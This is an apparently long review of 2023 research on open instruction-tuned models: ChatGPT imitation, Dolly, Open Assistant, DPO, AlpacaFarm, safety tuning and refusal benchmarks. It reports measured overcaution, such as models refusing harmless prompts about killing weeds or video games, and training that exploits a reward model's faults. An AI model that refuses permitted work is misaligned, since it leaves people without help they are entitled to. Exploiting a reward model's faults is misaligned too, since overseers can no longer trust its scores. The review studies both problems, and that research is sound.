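Gudibande and colleagues assembled a broad dataset from about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the two smaller LLaMA models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens. Seventy-one crowdworkers then compared the models' responses to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, with three people judging each pair. The researchers left programming questions out of this comparison because crowdworkers could not judge them reliably.

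The crowdworkers' favourable ratings levelled off quickly as the amount of data grew. To find out what the models had learned, the team also made a narrow dataset of 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers. The questions resembled those in Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 15 |
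| Narrow question data | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31 on this test. The broad data made both models worse, while the much smaller narrow dataset raised the larger one's score most of the way to ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitating one ability is feasible, but that imitating all of them would take an enormous and very varied dataset.

The scores may exaggerate the contrast. Natural Questions requires an exact match with the expected answer, so a model trained to reply in full sentences can lose marks for correct answers. Training on the narrow data led the model to answer in a few words, which probably accounts for some of its gain. The researchers acknowledge a tension between conversational training data and benchmarks of this type. But they also found no improvement from the broad data on MMLU, where answer style should matter less.

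The broad data changed how the models wrote. The team compared the models' outputs with a ChatGPT response to the same prompt, and compared a second ChatGPT response with the first to show how closely a perfect copy would match.

| Feature | Untuned LLaMA | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
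| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The score for authoritative tone had reached 99% after 20 million tokens. The models imitated ChatGPT's style long before training ended, but they did not acquire its knowledge. This explains how crowdworkers could rate them so highly, and it makes Alpaca's 90 wins weaker evidence of ability. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers', so using GPT-4 as the judge would not have solved the problem.

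The study was limited to base models of at most 13 billion parameters and to supervised fine-tuning. Gudibande and colleagues noted that preference training on a closed model's judgements might work better. They still recommended imitation to anyone who already has a strong base model and wants to avoid paying for instruction data.

### Whether copied style is enough for alignment research

Researchers studying refusals may need little more than a model that has copied another model's style. Gudibande and colleagues found that their models produced less toxic text as the training data increased, because the models learned to abstain as ChatGPT does. A model can refuse a harmful request without knowing much about the subject. With the weights of a model like Vicuna, researchers could look for the internal cause of its refusals or try to train them away, which they could not do with ChatGPT.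 The findings might not apply to ChatGPT, since a model that has imitated refusals may represent them differently from one that learned them through preference training. Alpaca was a poorer choice because its data contained so few refusals to imitate, although researchers could add some, as later safety studies did.

Copied style is a bigger problem in research on helpfulness. Gudibande and colleagues cite a view that training a model on answers it could not have known teaches it to guess. Suppose ChatGPT correctly gives the date of an obscure treaty that LLaMA has never learned. Training LLaMA on that answer can make it memorise the date, but it also trains it to give a confident date whenever someone asks for one. A researcher who studies false statements in such a model may be studying a side effect of imitation. But a fluent model that is often wrong is very useful for studying how people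 misjudge answers.

An imitation model is a cheap starting point for preference training, and it already writes responses worth comparing. But text-davinci-003 had been through RLHF, and Alpaca had already absorbed some of the effects by imitating it. An experiment that applies RLHF to Alpaca therefore cannot show what RLHF does to a model that has never been exposed to it. Gudibande and colleagues make the general point that some scientific questions are hard to answer when a closed model is part of the training.

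Researchers could avoid this problem by not copying an assistant. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues started with LLaMA and a small set of seed examples, and trained a model to read a web document and write an instruction that the document would answer. They then had it select the best pairs and fine-tuned LLaMA on those. After two rounds, their model ranked first on the public Alpaca leaderboard among LLaMA-based models that had not learned from another model's outputs. A group in 2022 could have tried the same procedure on GPT-NeoX-20B without an OpenAI account, though a weaker base model would probably have chosen its examples less well.

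## Dolly, Open Assistant and DPO: the 2023 methods without LLaMA

Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala all began with LLaMA, so their success does not show how far researchers could have got with the base models of 2022. Three other projects from the spring of 2023 are better evidence because they applied similar training to GPT-J, GPT-2, and a newer family of models no stronger than GPT-J.

### Dolly and its two sets of examples

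In March 2023 Databricks trained the 2021 base model GPT-J on the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca, and named the result Dolly, after the cloned sheep. The original training run took 30 minutes on one machine with eight A100 graphics processors, or four processor-hours, according to Databricks' *dolly-v1-6b Model Card*. It cost less than $30, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Free Dolly*, a repost of a later company announcement. Databricks later trained another version with ten passes through the examples instead of one.

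Conover and colleagues published responses from GPT-J before the training and from Dolly, the resulting model. When they asked for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe, GPT-J produced a discussion between named commenters, one of whom advised against writing love letters to dead people. Dolly wrote a letter with a greeting and a signature, though it told Poe "I never wanted to see you again". When they asked for five science fiction books, GPT-J wrote about procrastination. Dolly gave a numbered list, but it listed *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice and included *The Lord of the Rings*, a fantasy novel.

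Databricks chose these examples and sells the platform on which it trained Dolly, so the examples may make the model look better than it is. But the difference between a letter and a comment thread is obvious without a careful evaluation. Conover and colleagues wrote that they were struck by the change in behaviour, not the quality of the text.

Dolly still depended on OpenAI, because OpenAI's ban on competing models covered the Alpaca data. Many people asked whether they could use Dolly commercially, and Databricks chief executive Ali Ghodsi told SiliconANGLE (2023) that the answer was "unfortunately 'no'". Databricks therefore held a contest in which its 5,000 employees wrote new examples. They wrote question-and-answer dialogue, text summaries and creative prose, among other things (Tech Brew, *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data*, 2023).

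The employees produced about 15,000 examples in March and April 2023, covering kinds of request described in the InstructGPT paper. Databricks used them to make Dolly 2.0 from Pythia-12B, a base model by EleutherAI. Pythia-12B is a fair substitute for a 2022 model, although its developers described it only in 2023. On the average of seven benchmarks in Databricks' *dolly-v2-12b Model Card*, it did slightly worse than GPT-J, which has half as many parameters.

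| Benchmark | GPT-J | Dolly 1 | Pythia-12B | Dolly 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 38.2% | 41.0% | 36.4% | 40.8% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 62.2% | 63.0% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| ARC Challenge (harder science) | 36.3% | 38.5% | 34.6% | 38.8% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 65.1% | 64.3% | 63.6% | 61.6% |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | 66.3% | 67.7% | 66.8% | 70.8% |
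| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.1% | 77.4% | 76.0% | 75.8% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 65.6% | 68.8% | 67.3% | 56.8% |
| Geometric mean | 56.6% | 58.3% | 56.0% | 56.8% |

Most of these differences are small. GPT-NeoX-20B, which had not been trained to follow requests, had a mean of 60.2%, higher than either Dolly model. Databricks concluded that the benchmarks did not measure the change in the model's behavior. Flan-T5 had shown the opposite pattern, scoring well on benchmarks but answering open-ended requests poorly.

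Dolly 2.0 is better evidence than Dolly 1 of what was possible in 2022, because it needed no closed model at any stage. Its 15,000 examples are close in number to the roughly 13,000 prompts OpenAI used for InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning. If each example took ten minutes and the writers earned $15 an hour, the set would have cost $37,500, which a funded research group could have paid before ChatGPT existed.

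The result would have been a fairly poor assistant. Databricks reported that Dolly 2.0 struggled with arithmetic, dates, programming and open-ended questions, and lacked some of the original model's abilities, such as writing well-formatted letters. The company suspected that the size and make-up of the training data explained Dolly 2.0's lower scores on some benchmarks, but had not tested this.

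### Conversations written by volunteers

Open Assistant began in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and published its data in April 2023. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers contributed through a website.

The site stored each conversation as a tree. Suppose one volunteer asks how to keep basil alive indoors. Several others reply as the assistant, and more volunteers rank the replies. Someone playing the user then responds to one of them, perhaps saying that the kitchen has no window, and this response starts a new level of the tree. Any path from the opening question down the tree is a complete conversation that can be used for supervised fine-tuning. The rankings provide comparisons for training a reward model.

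Each task took only a few minutes, so the project lost little when a volunteer left. Writing opening questions was so popular that the site chose among them by lottery. Writing the assistant's replies was harder because it often required some research, and it earned more points on a public leaderboard. Volunteers also labelled messages for spam, quality and harmful content, and moderators kept a "Trollboard" of the contributors with the most complaints.

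The dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, mostly English and Spanish, and 461,292 quality ratings. Many of its 66,497 conversation trees contain only an opening question that the lottery did not pick. The 10,968 finished trees contain 92,365 messages.

This data is useful for research on refusals because researchers could read the project's guidelines next to the replies that volunteers wrote under them, which they could not do with ChatGPT's refusals. Volunteers were asked to turn down requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content, but not to reject broad categories of request. If a request involved a dangerous activity, the assistant was supposed to point out the danger.

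*How Far Can Camels Go?* trained LLaMA on both human-written datasets, so its results separate the quality of the data from that of the base model. The table compares the two datasets with Alpaca's on the study's GPT-4 preference test and its toxicity test.

| Data used to tune LLaMA | Average response in the data | Preferred to text-davinci-003 (7B) | Toxic outputs (7B) | Toxic outputs (13B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
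| None | – | Not tested | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Dolly 2.0 | 91 tokens | 11.0% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Alpaca | 65 tokens | 21.4% | 63.2% | 58.1% |
| Open Assistant | 213 tokens | 51.4% | 39.2% | 5.2% |

The volunteers' data produced far better results than the employees'. The judge's bias toward long answers probably explains some of the difference in preference scores, but not the fall in toxicity. Human-written conversations evidently taught models to avoid toxic text almost as well as ChatGPT's replies did, at least in the case of the larger LLaMA. However, Kilcher and colleagues could not rule out that some volunteers had used automated tools, so a few of the "human" replies may have come from ChatGPT.

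The project then trained its own assistants on several base models, and FastEval, an outside evaluation project, tested them. The Elo rating, like a chess rating, is calculated from comparisons, in this case between models' responses. OpenAI Evals is a collection of tests that OpenAI published.

| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | Elo rating | OpenAI Evals | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
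| Pythia-12B, untuned | 60.3% | – | – | – |
| Pythia-12B, SFT | 60.3% | 997 | 0.10 | 10% |
| LLaMA 33B, SFT | 68.0% | 979 | 0.52 | 20% |
| LLaMA 33B, SFT then RLHF | 68.5% | 1068 | 0.51 | 15% |
| ChatGPT | – | 1110 | 0.87 | 72% |

The Pythia assistant's Elo rating was 18 points higher than that of the LLaMA assistant that was also trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Under the usual Elo formula, that means winning about 53% of comparisons. But the LLaMA assistant solved twice as many programming problems and scored five times as high on OpenAI's tests. The comparison is rough, because the LLaMA model was nearly three times as large and the two were not trained on identical mixtures of data. Kilcher and colleagues noted that the rankings differed, and suggested either that automatic evaluations are unsuitable or that the models have different strengths.

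RLHF helped less than it had helped InstructGPT. It raised the LLaMA assistant's Elo rating by 89 points but lowered its programming score. Kilcher and colleagues think this was probably because their volunteers had ranked replies written by people, while OpenAI's labellers had ranked outputs from the model that OpenAI was going to train. OpenAI's reward model was therefore trained on examples of that model's typical mistakes. If this is right, a group in 2022 could not have obtained good preference data by ranking answers it already had. It would have needed a model to generate the responses, though a fine-tuned GPT-J could have done that.

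Open Assistant's method did not depend on LLaMA or on a closed model. But the project recruited its 13,500 volunteers just after ChatGPT had made assistants famous, and that many people probably would not have worked unpaid on an imitation of InstructGPT in the summer of 2022.

### Preference training without reinforcement learning

In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford published a much simpler way to train on comparisons, usually called DPO. Their paper, *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a model can learn from comparisons directly, without a separate reward model or PPO.

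Their derivation starts from the goal that PPO pursues, a high reward with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E is the average over the responses that the model in training, π, gives to prompt x, and π₀ is the SFT model. For any reward r, one model achieves the highest possible value of this quantity:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the goal gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). Training cannot change Z(x), and the KL divergence is smallest, at 0, when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best model.

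Suppose there are only two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the SFT model gives them equally often. If β is 0.5, the exponential terms are about 7.4 and 1, so the best model gives the better response 88% of the time. A larger β would keep the split closer to even.

With real text, nobody can calculate Z(x), because it would require a sum over every possible response. DPO avoids the problem by solving the equation for the reward:

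r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for any two responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward model's loss, which uses only the difference between their rewards. Putting the remaining terms into that loss, with the model in training in place of π\*, gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(β log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)))

As before, y₁ is the preferred response. When training starts, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose the logarithm for y₁ later rises to 2 and the one for the other response falls to −3. With β at 0.1, the difference multiplied by β is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47.

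Training on this loss makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, with larger changes for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues tried raising one probability and lowering the other without this weighting, the model's summaries degenerated into the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

DPO needs two networks, the model in training and the frozen SFT model, while PPO needs four. It also removes the slow step in which the model generates new responses during training. This was a large saving for academics with little computing power, though they needed human comparisons as much as before.

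### Three experiments on small models

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on GPT-2-large, GPT-J and Pythia-2.8B. The task for GPT-2-large, released in 2019, was to continue film reviews positively. The team fine-tuned the model on reviews, had it write four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used a sentiment classifier to pick the better one in each of the six possible pairs. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence from the starting model, even compared with a version of PPO that received its rewards directly from the classifier.

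For summarisation, the team used OpenAI's public comparisons and the supervised GPT-J summariser that CarperAI had released. GPT-4 judged each model's summaries against human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at temperature 0. PPO's results worsened much more than DPO's at higher temperatures. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%.

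Volunteers then compared the two models' summaries directly and chose DPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. The 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so people probably preferred DPO, but perhaps only slightly. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and chose DPO 54% of the time when the prompt called for a concise summary, and 47% when it did not. Rafailov and colleagues used the conciseness prompt for their main results because GPT-4's choices with it agreed better with the volunteers' overall.

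The third experiment is the closest to training an assistant. The team trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then used GPT-4 to compare its replies to single requests with the replies Anthropic's labellers had preferred. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred replies. It did about as well as a method that needs much more compute because it generates 128 replies and keeps the one a reward model scores highest.

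This experiment had no proper comparison with PPO. The team tried a public PPO model trained on the same data with trlX, but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia-2.8B. They treated the 128-reply method as a rough substitute for PPO.

The sample replies show that the model had little factual knowledge. When asked for 7 plus 2, it correctly answered nine, then described an "arithmetic-prefix method" that does not exist. GPT-4 judged this reply worse than the "11" in Anthropic's data. The model also invented an alliance in its account of how the United States entered the Second World War.

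But the model could refuse requests. When a user asked for the home address of an heir to the Hyatt hotel fortune, it produced a refusal that called looking up private information without consent unlawful and irresponsible, and told the user to stop. A base model with fewer than 3 billion parameters had learned to do this from public comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues did not measure how often it refused or whether it also refused harmless requests, but anyone with the weights could have done so.

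### The missing dialogue model

DPO needs an SFT model to start from, and Rafailov and colleagues wrote that for their dialogue experiment "no pre-trained SFT model is available". Quoted out of context, this could seem to support the view that the lack of open assistants held back research.

The statement is true in a narrow sense, because DPO assumes that the responses in the comparisons came from the starting model or a similar one. Anthropic's closed models wrote the responses in its comparisons, so outsiders could not start from the right model. OpenAI's summaries raised a similar difficulty, but outsiders could start from CarperAI's summariser, which had gone through comparable training.

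Open instruction-tuned models existed by May 2023. Databricks had made a small version of Dolly 2.0 from Pythia-2.8B, the base model Rafailov and colleagues used. This Dolly model would probably have been a poor starting point for DPO, because it had learned to write like Databricks employees rather than like Anthropic's assistant.

The DPO team solved the problem by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on only the preferred responses in Anthropic's data. This made such responses likely under the starting model, as DPO requires, and required no extra data. Havrilla and colleagues did nearly the same thing before running PPO. The missing model therefore added one round of supervised fine-tuning to the DPO team's work.

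Most of what Rafailov and colleagues needed for DPO was available by the end of 2022, including GPT-2, GPT-J, the supervised summariser and both sets of human comparisons. GPT-4, which they used as a judge, was not yet available, but people could have done the judging. The formula for π\* was older, and they cite works for it going back to 2007. The field lacked the idea of solving that formula for the reward.

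### The same training on different base models

None of this shows that a weak base model makes a good assistant. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, researchers tested this directly by training four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of data, which included Flan, Dolly 2.0, Open Assistant, and responses from ChatGPT and GPT-4. The programming column gives the share of problems each model solved at least once in ten attempts.

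| Base model | Tokens in pretraining | MMLU | School mathematics | Programming | Preferred to text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 180 billion | 32.6% | 13.5% | 8.9% | 25.9% |
| Pythia | 300 billion | 34.8% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 23.5% |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 44.8% | 25.0% | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 49.2% | 37.0% | 33.9% | 57.3% |

OPT was available in 2022, and Pythia is of similar quality. LLaMA beat both by a wide margin on every test, and GPT-4 rated its responses above text-davinci-003's about twice as often as it did OPT's or Pythia's. The models are nearly the same size and had the same assistant training, so the difference must come from pretraining. The researchers attribute it mainly to the amount of text, though the quality of the text may also have mattered.

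This is strong evidence against the suggestion by Conover and colleagues that ChatGPT's advantage might come more from instruction data than from a better base model. But their suggestion is partly right. With LLaMA 7B as the base model, replacing Dolly 2.0's data with Open Assistant's raised the win rate by 40 percentage points, while replacing OPT with LLaMA and keeping the data the same raised it by 23.

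OPT and Pythia, trained on the good mixture, also did slightly better than LLaMA 7B trained on Alpaca's data, which had a win rate of 21.4%. On this measure, someone could have built an assistant about as good as Alpaca from a 2022 base model. But a group in 2022 would have had trouble assembling the mixture, because much of it came from ChatGPT and GPT-4. The group might have partly compensated by using GPT-NeoX-20B, which is larger than any of these models and was the strongest of the older base models in Databricks' tests.

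A win rate can also hide errors. Against text-davinci-003, GPT-4 preferred the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on the full mixture 48.6% of the time, and a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA trained only on the human-written part 43.4% of the time. But the larger model did better when 18 researchers and students judged whether each response was acceptable on its own, with no significant errors or repetition.

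### What a weak model can show

An experiment that was possible in 2022 may not have been worth doing. Whether a model like GPT-J could have given useful results depends on what the experiment compares.

GPT-J was good enough for comparing training methods. In the summarisation experiment, DPO and PPO started from the same supervised fine-tuned GPT-J, so its weaknesses affected both. The comparison could still have come out differently on a stronger model, and Rafailov and colleagues left larger models to future work. But DPO did well on three base models and three tasks, which makes it less likely that the result depended on any one of them.

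For refusals, a weak model's successes are easier to interpret than its failures. If Pythia-2.8B declines to look up an address after training on public comparisons, then those comparisons can teach a model to refuse, and researchers can study how. But if a weak model fails to learn, the cause may be the base model rather than the data. Open Assistant's data reduced toxic outputs to 39.2% in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and to 5.2% in the 13-billion-parameter one. Someone who had tried only the smaller model would have concluded that the volunteers' conversations were much less effective than they were.

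Weak models were least useful for research on helpfulness. An assistant may give false answers because it favours answers that please the user, copies a confident style or lacks the information. With Dolly or Pythia-2.8B, lack of information is nearly always a plausible explanation. Researchers could study whether such a model attempts a request, asks for missing details or keeps to a requested format. They could learn much less about why a capable assistant misleads people, because they would first have to show that the weak model could have given the right answer.

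## Studies of refusal and helpfulness that used Alpaca and its successors

Between May and October 2023, academic groups published several studies of refusals, helpfulness and preference training that used Alpaca, its data or newer open assistants. The papers give enough detail to judge whether GPT-J, Flan-T5 or another open model from 2022 would have worked instead.

### Simulated judges for preference training

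Alpaca did not make human comparisons cheaper. Two months after its release, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), including several of Alpaca's creators, used language models as judges in *AlpacaFarm* to find out which training methods work best. A researcher could try many methods with simulated judges and then pay for human comparisons only for the most promising one.

In AlpacaFarm, researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 of Alpaca's examples. The resulting model wrote pairs of responses to 10,000 other instructions, and 13 simulated judges chose the better response in each pair. The judges were closed language models with varying prompts. For the training data, the researchers also reversed a quarter of the judges' choices at random.

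The team added these errors to the simulated judges because a single GPT-4 judge was too consistent. It agreed with the majority of three human judges about as often as another person did (65% and 66%). But when the team trained models on human comparisons, pushing the reward model's score too high eventually made the responses worse, because the reward model had learned from noisy judgements and training exploited its faults. The noisy simulated judges reproduced this decline but the single GPT-4 judge did not, so a researcher who relied on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer.

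The table shows how often judges preferred each model's responses to those of text-davinci-003. Simulated judges supplied both the training comparisons and the final verdicts for the first column of results, and people supplied both for the second.

| Method | Simulated judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned LLaMA 7B | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the preferred responses | 36.6% | 37.9% |
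| SFT, then expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT, keeping the best of 1,024 responses | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 46.8% | Not tested |
| SFT, then PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |

Expert iteration uses the reward model to pick the best of many responses, then fine-tunes on the ones it picks. The simulated and human rankings of 11 systems had a correlation of 0.98, but that includes easy cases, such as ranking GPT-4 above untuned LLaMA. Among the models the team trained itself, the correlation was 0.94.

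The method in the third row resembles FeedME, which OpenAI used for text-davinci-002. The third-row model and the PPO model in the last row started from the same SFT model and used the same human comparisons, unlike text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. PPO did 17 points better. Some of that gain reflects length, since PPO roughly doubled the length of the responses and both kinds of judge preferred longer ones.

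The 10,000 human comparisons cost $3,000, at a median wage of $21 an hour. Each took under a minute because the responses were short. Simulated comparisons cost $6 per thousand. Ten thousand comparisons is a fifth of what a reward model usually needs, according to Hugging Face's guide, but it was enough to raise the win rate from 44% to 55%. Cost was therefore a weaker obstacle than it had seemed, at least for a single experiment on simple requests.

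Dubois and colleagues used Alpaca's data but made their own SFT model from LLaMA. GPT-J could have taken LLaMA's place, as Dolly showed, and a group with its own demonstrations could have run the human half of the study in 2022. GPT-4, a closed model released only in March 2023, would have been harder to replace, because the simulated half needed a model that judges about as well as a person.

### A few hundred refusals added to Alpaca's data

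Alpaca's training data contained few refusals, which made it a convenient starting point for measuring the effect of adding them. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues took 2,000 questions from a public Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers. They had GPT-3.5-turbo turn each question into an instruction, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. The model then wrote a safe response to each instruction, usually a refusal.

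The researchers added 100 to 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 of Alpaca's and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, another open base model, on the mix. They used LoRA, so two graphics cards were enough. The three base models gave similar results, and the figures below are for LLaMA 7B.

Without the safety examples, 44 of the first 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 100 examples made the responses less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 reduced the harm substantially. General ability hardly changed. The win rate against text-davinci-003 was 30.2% with no safety examples, 34.2% with 500 and 33.0% with 2,000, differences within the margin of error.

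But the model trained on 2,000 safety examples also responded badly, typically by refusing, to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as a question about killing weeds. The general tests did not reveal this fault because they contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The form of the request also affected safety. The model that Bianchi and colleagues trained on the original questions complied with malicious instructions more often than the one trained on those questions rewritten as instructions. Even the model trained without safety examples usually gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a prejudiced claim, but it would write an argument for the same claim on request. A test that only asks for a model's opinions could therefore make it look much safer than it is.

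The team measured harm mainly with a small classifier, which also rated ordinary, harmless answers as harmful. Retraining the classifier with helpful conversations fixed this, and the trend remained. Two of the researchers also compared responses without knowing which model wrote them, and generally found those from the safety-tuned models safer.

A group could have done most of this in 2022. Anthropic's questions were public, GPT-J was available, and people could have written 500 refusals in about 17 hours, at two minutes each. The general instruction examples would have been more work, although Databricks employees later wrote 15,000 for Dolly 2.0 in a few weeks. In 2020, Xu and colleagues had already varied the amount of safety training for a chatbot and found that too much made it overcautious. Bianchi and colleagues extended this to requests for help and to refusals that give a reason.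 Their figure of 500 to 1,000 examples is less general than the trade-off between safety and overcaution, because GPT-J might have needed a different number.

### Measuring needless refusals

The 50 harmless prompts came from an early version of *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). The full test has 250 safe prompts, of ten kinds, that resemble dangerous requests. Some use a word with two meanings, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. Others ask about violence in video games, the definition of a crime, or a fictional character's private details. Another 200 prompts are unsafe versions of safe ones, changed as little as possible, such as one about killing a person. These help identify models that score well on the safe prompts by agreeing to everything.

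The researchers read every response themselves and distinguished full refusals from partial ones, in which a model objects but gives part of the answer. They tested Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model and Mistral 7B, each with and without a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that stressed safety. They also tested GPT-4.

| Model | Safe prompts fully refused | Safe prompts partly refused | Unsafe prompts fully refused | Unsafe prompts partly refused |
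|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 without it | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% | 2.0% |

With its original prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that mention violence or crime in a safe setting. It refused to explain how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, although it identified the question as being about a game. Most of GPT-4's full refusals were to questions about fictional characters' private details.

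Röttger and colleagues think that models learn to react to particular words. If "kill" appears in safety training almost only in dangerous requests, a model can easily learn to refuse whenever it appears. They could not check this for Llama 2 or Mistral because Meta and Mistral AI had not published their training data. The results of Bianchi and colleagues support the explanation. They knew that their safety data paired harmful requests with safe responses, and they saw the same excessive refusals appear as they added more of it.

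The test had practical effects. After Röttger and colleagues published an early version, and after other criticism, Meta stopped recommending the system prompt. Mistral added a note that its model was intentionally unmoderated.

Röttger and colleagues needed assistants that had learned to refuse. Anyone can run their prompts on any model that writes text, but T0 and Flan-T5 would have been useless for this study because a model that never refuses passes every safe prompt and fails every unsafe one. InstructGPT seldom refused, and BlenderBot 3 left refusals to a separate filter.

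However, they did not need those assistants to be open. They judged only the responses, and they tested GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface. Someone could have started similar work on ChatGPT in December 2022. They also did not test Alpaca, which refused too little to be interesting. Open weights mainly made the results easier to repeat, because GPT-4's answers had changed slightly since the early version of the paper, even at temperature 0.

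### Separate judgements of help and harm

If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. A judge choosing between them must weigh helpfulness against harm, and different judges will weigh them differently. Two overlapping teams at Peking University therefore asked people to judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately.

For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had Alpaca 7B write several answers to each of thousands of provocative questions, most of them from the Anthropic collection that Bianchi and colleagues used. More than 70 crowdworkers checked each answer for 14 kinds of harm, including privacy violations and incitement to violence. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The larger of the two datasets has 361,903 comparisons for each quality.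 The crowdworkers agreed on whether an answer was safe 82% of the time, but on only 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons.

Dai, Pan and colleagues explained in *Safe RLHF* (2023) how to train on such data. An ordinary reward model, R, learns from the helpfulness rankings. A second model, C, gives each response a cost, which should be positive if the response is harmful and negative if it is harmless. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful response, the cost model minimises

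−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂))

where s is 1 for a response that people labelled harmful and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is the usual loss for comparisons, which leaves the zero point arbitrary. The other two fix zero as the boundary between harmless and harmful. A harmless response with a cost of −2 adds about 0.13 to the loss, and one with a cost of 2 adds about 2.13.

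The assistant then learns to maximise R − λC, where R is the reward and C is the cost. The weight λ rises while the average cost is above a chosen limit and falls once it is below. Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question has a reward of 2 and a cost of 3, while a refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −2. If λ is 0.1, the answer scores 1.7 and the refusal 0.7, so training favours the answer. If λ is 1, they score −1 and 2.5, so training favours the refusal. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights. Very high and very low ones improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable weight.

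"Safe RLHF" (Dai et al., 2023) trained Alpaca 7B in three rounds, collecting new comparisons of the current model's responses each time. On the paper's test prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human evaluations, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with Alpaca. Many of the test prompts were about dangerous subjects, so these results don't show how often the model refused harmless requests.

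Ji and colleagues also compared different kinds of training data. In this table, GPT-4 judged each model against the original Alpaca 7B.

| Training | Win rate for helpfulness | Win rate for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate judgements, adjustable weight | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| One combined judgement, ordinary PPO | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, ordinary PPO | 64.9% | 66.2% |

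Anthropic's comparisons, already public in 2022, did almost as well as the new combined judgements. The large improvement came from separating the two questions, the adjustable weight, or both. A research group could have studied the conflict between help and harm with existing data, but studying this solution required new human judgements.

Dai and colleagues said they chose Alpaca because it was a manageable size with basic chat abilities, and because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt. Alpaca had rejected none of the 40 questions in the LaMini-LM test, but it could give a harmless answer without refusing. When asked how to "get rid of homeless people", it suggested affordable housing and mental health care.

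T0's answers would have been too short for this work. A GPT-J tuned on general demonstrations would probably have produced a usable mixture of harmful and harmless answers, though judges might have spent much of their effort choosing between incoherent answers. Alpaca improved the quality of the comparisons, but researchers still had to pay for the labour. Dai and colleagues described the cost as substantial, even at average wages of $7 to $9 an hour.

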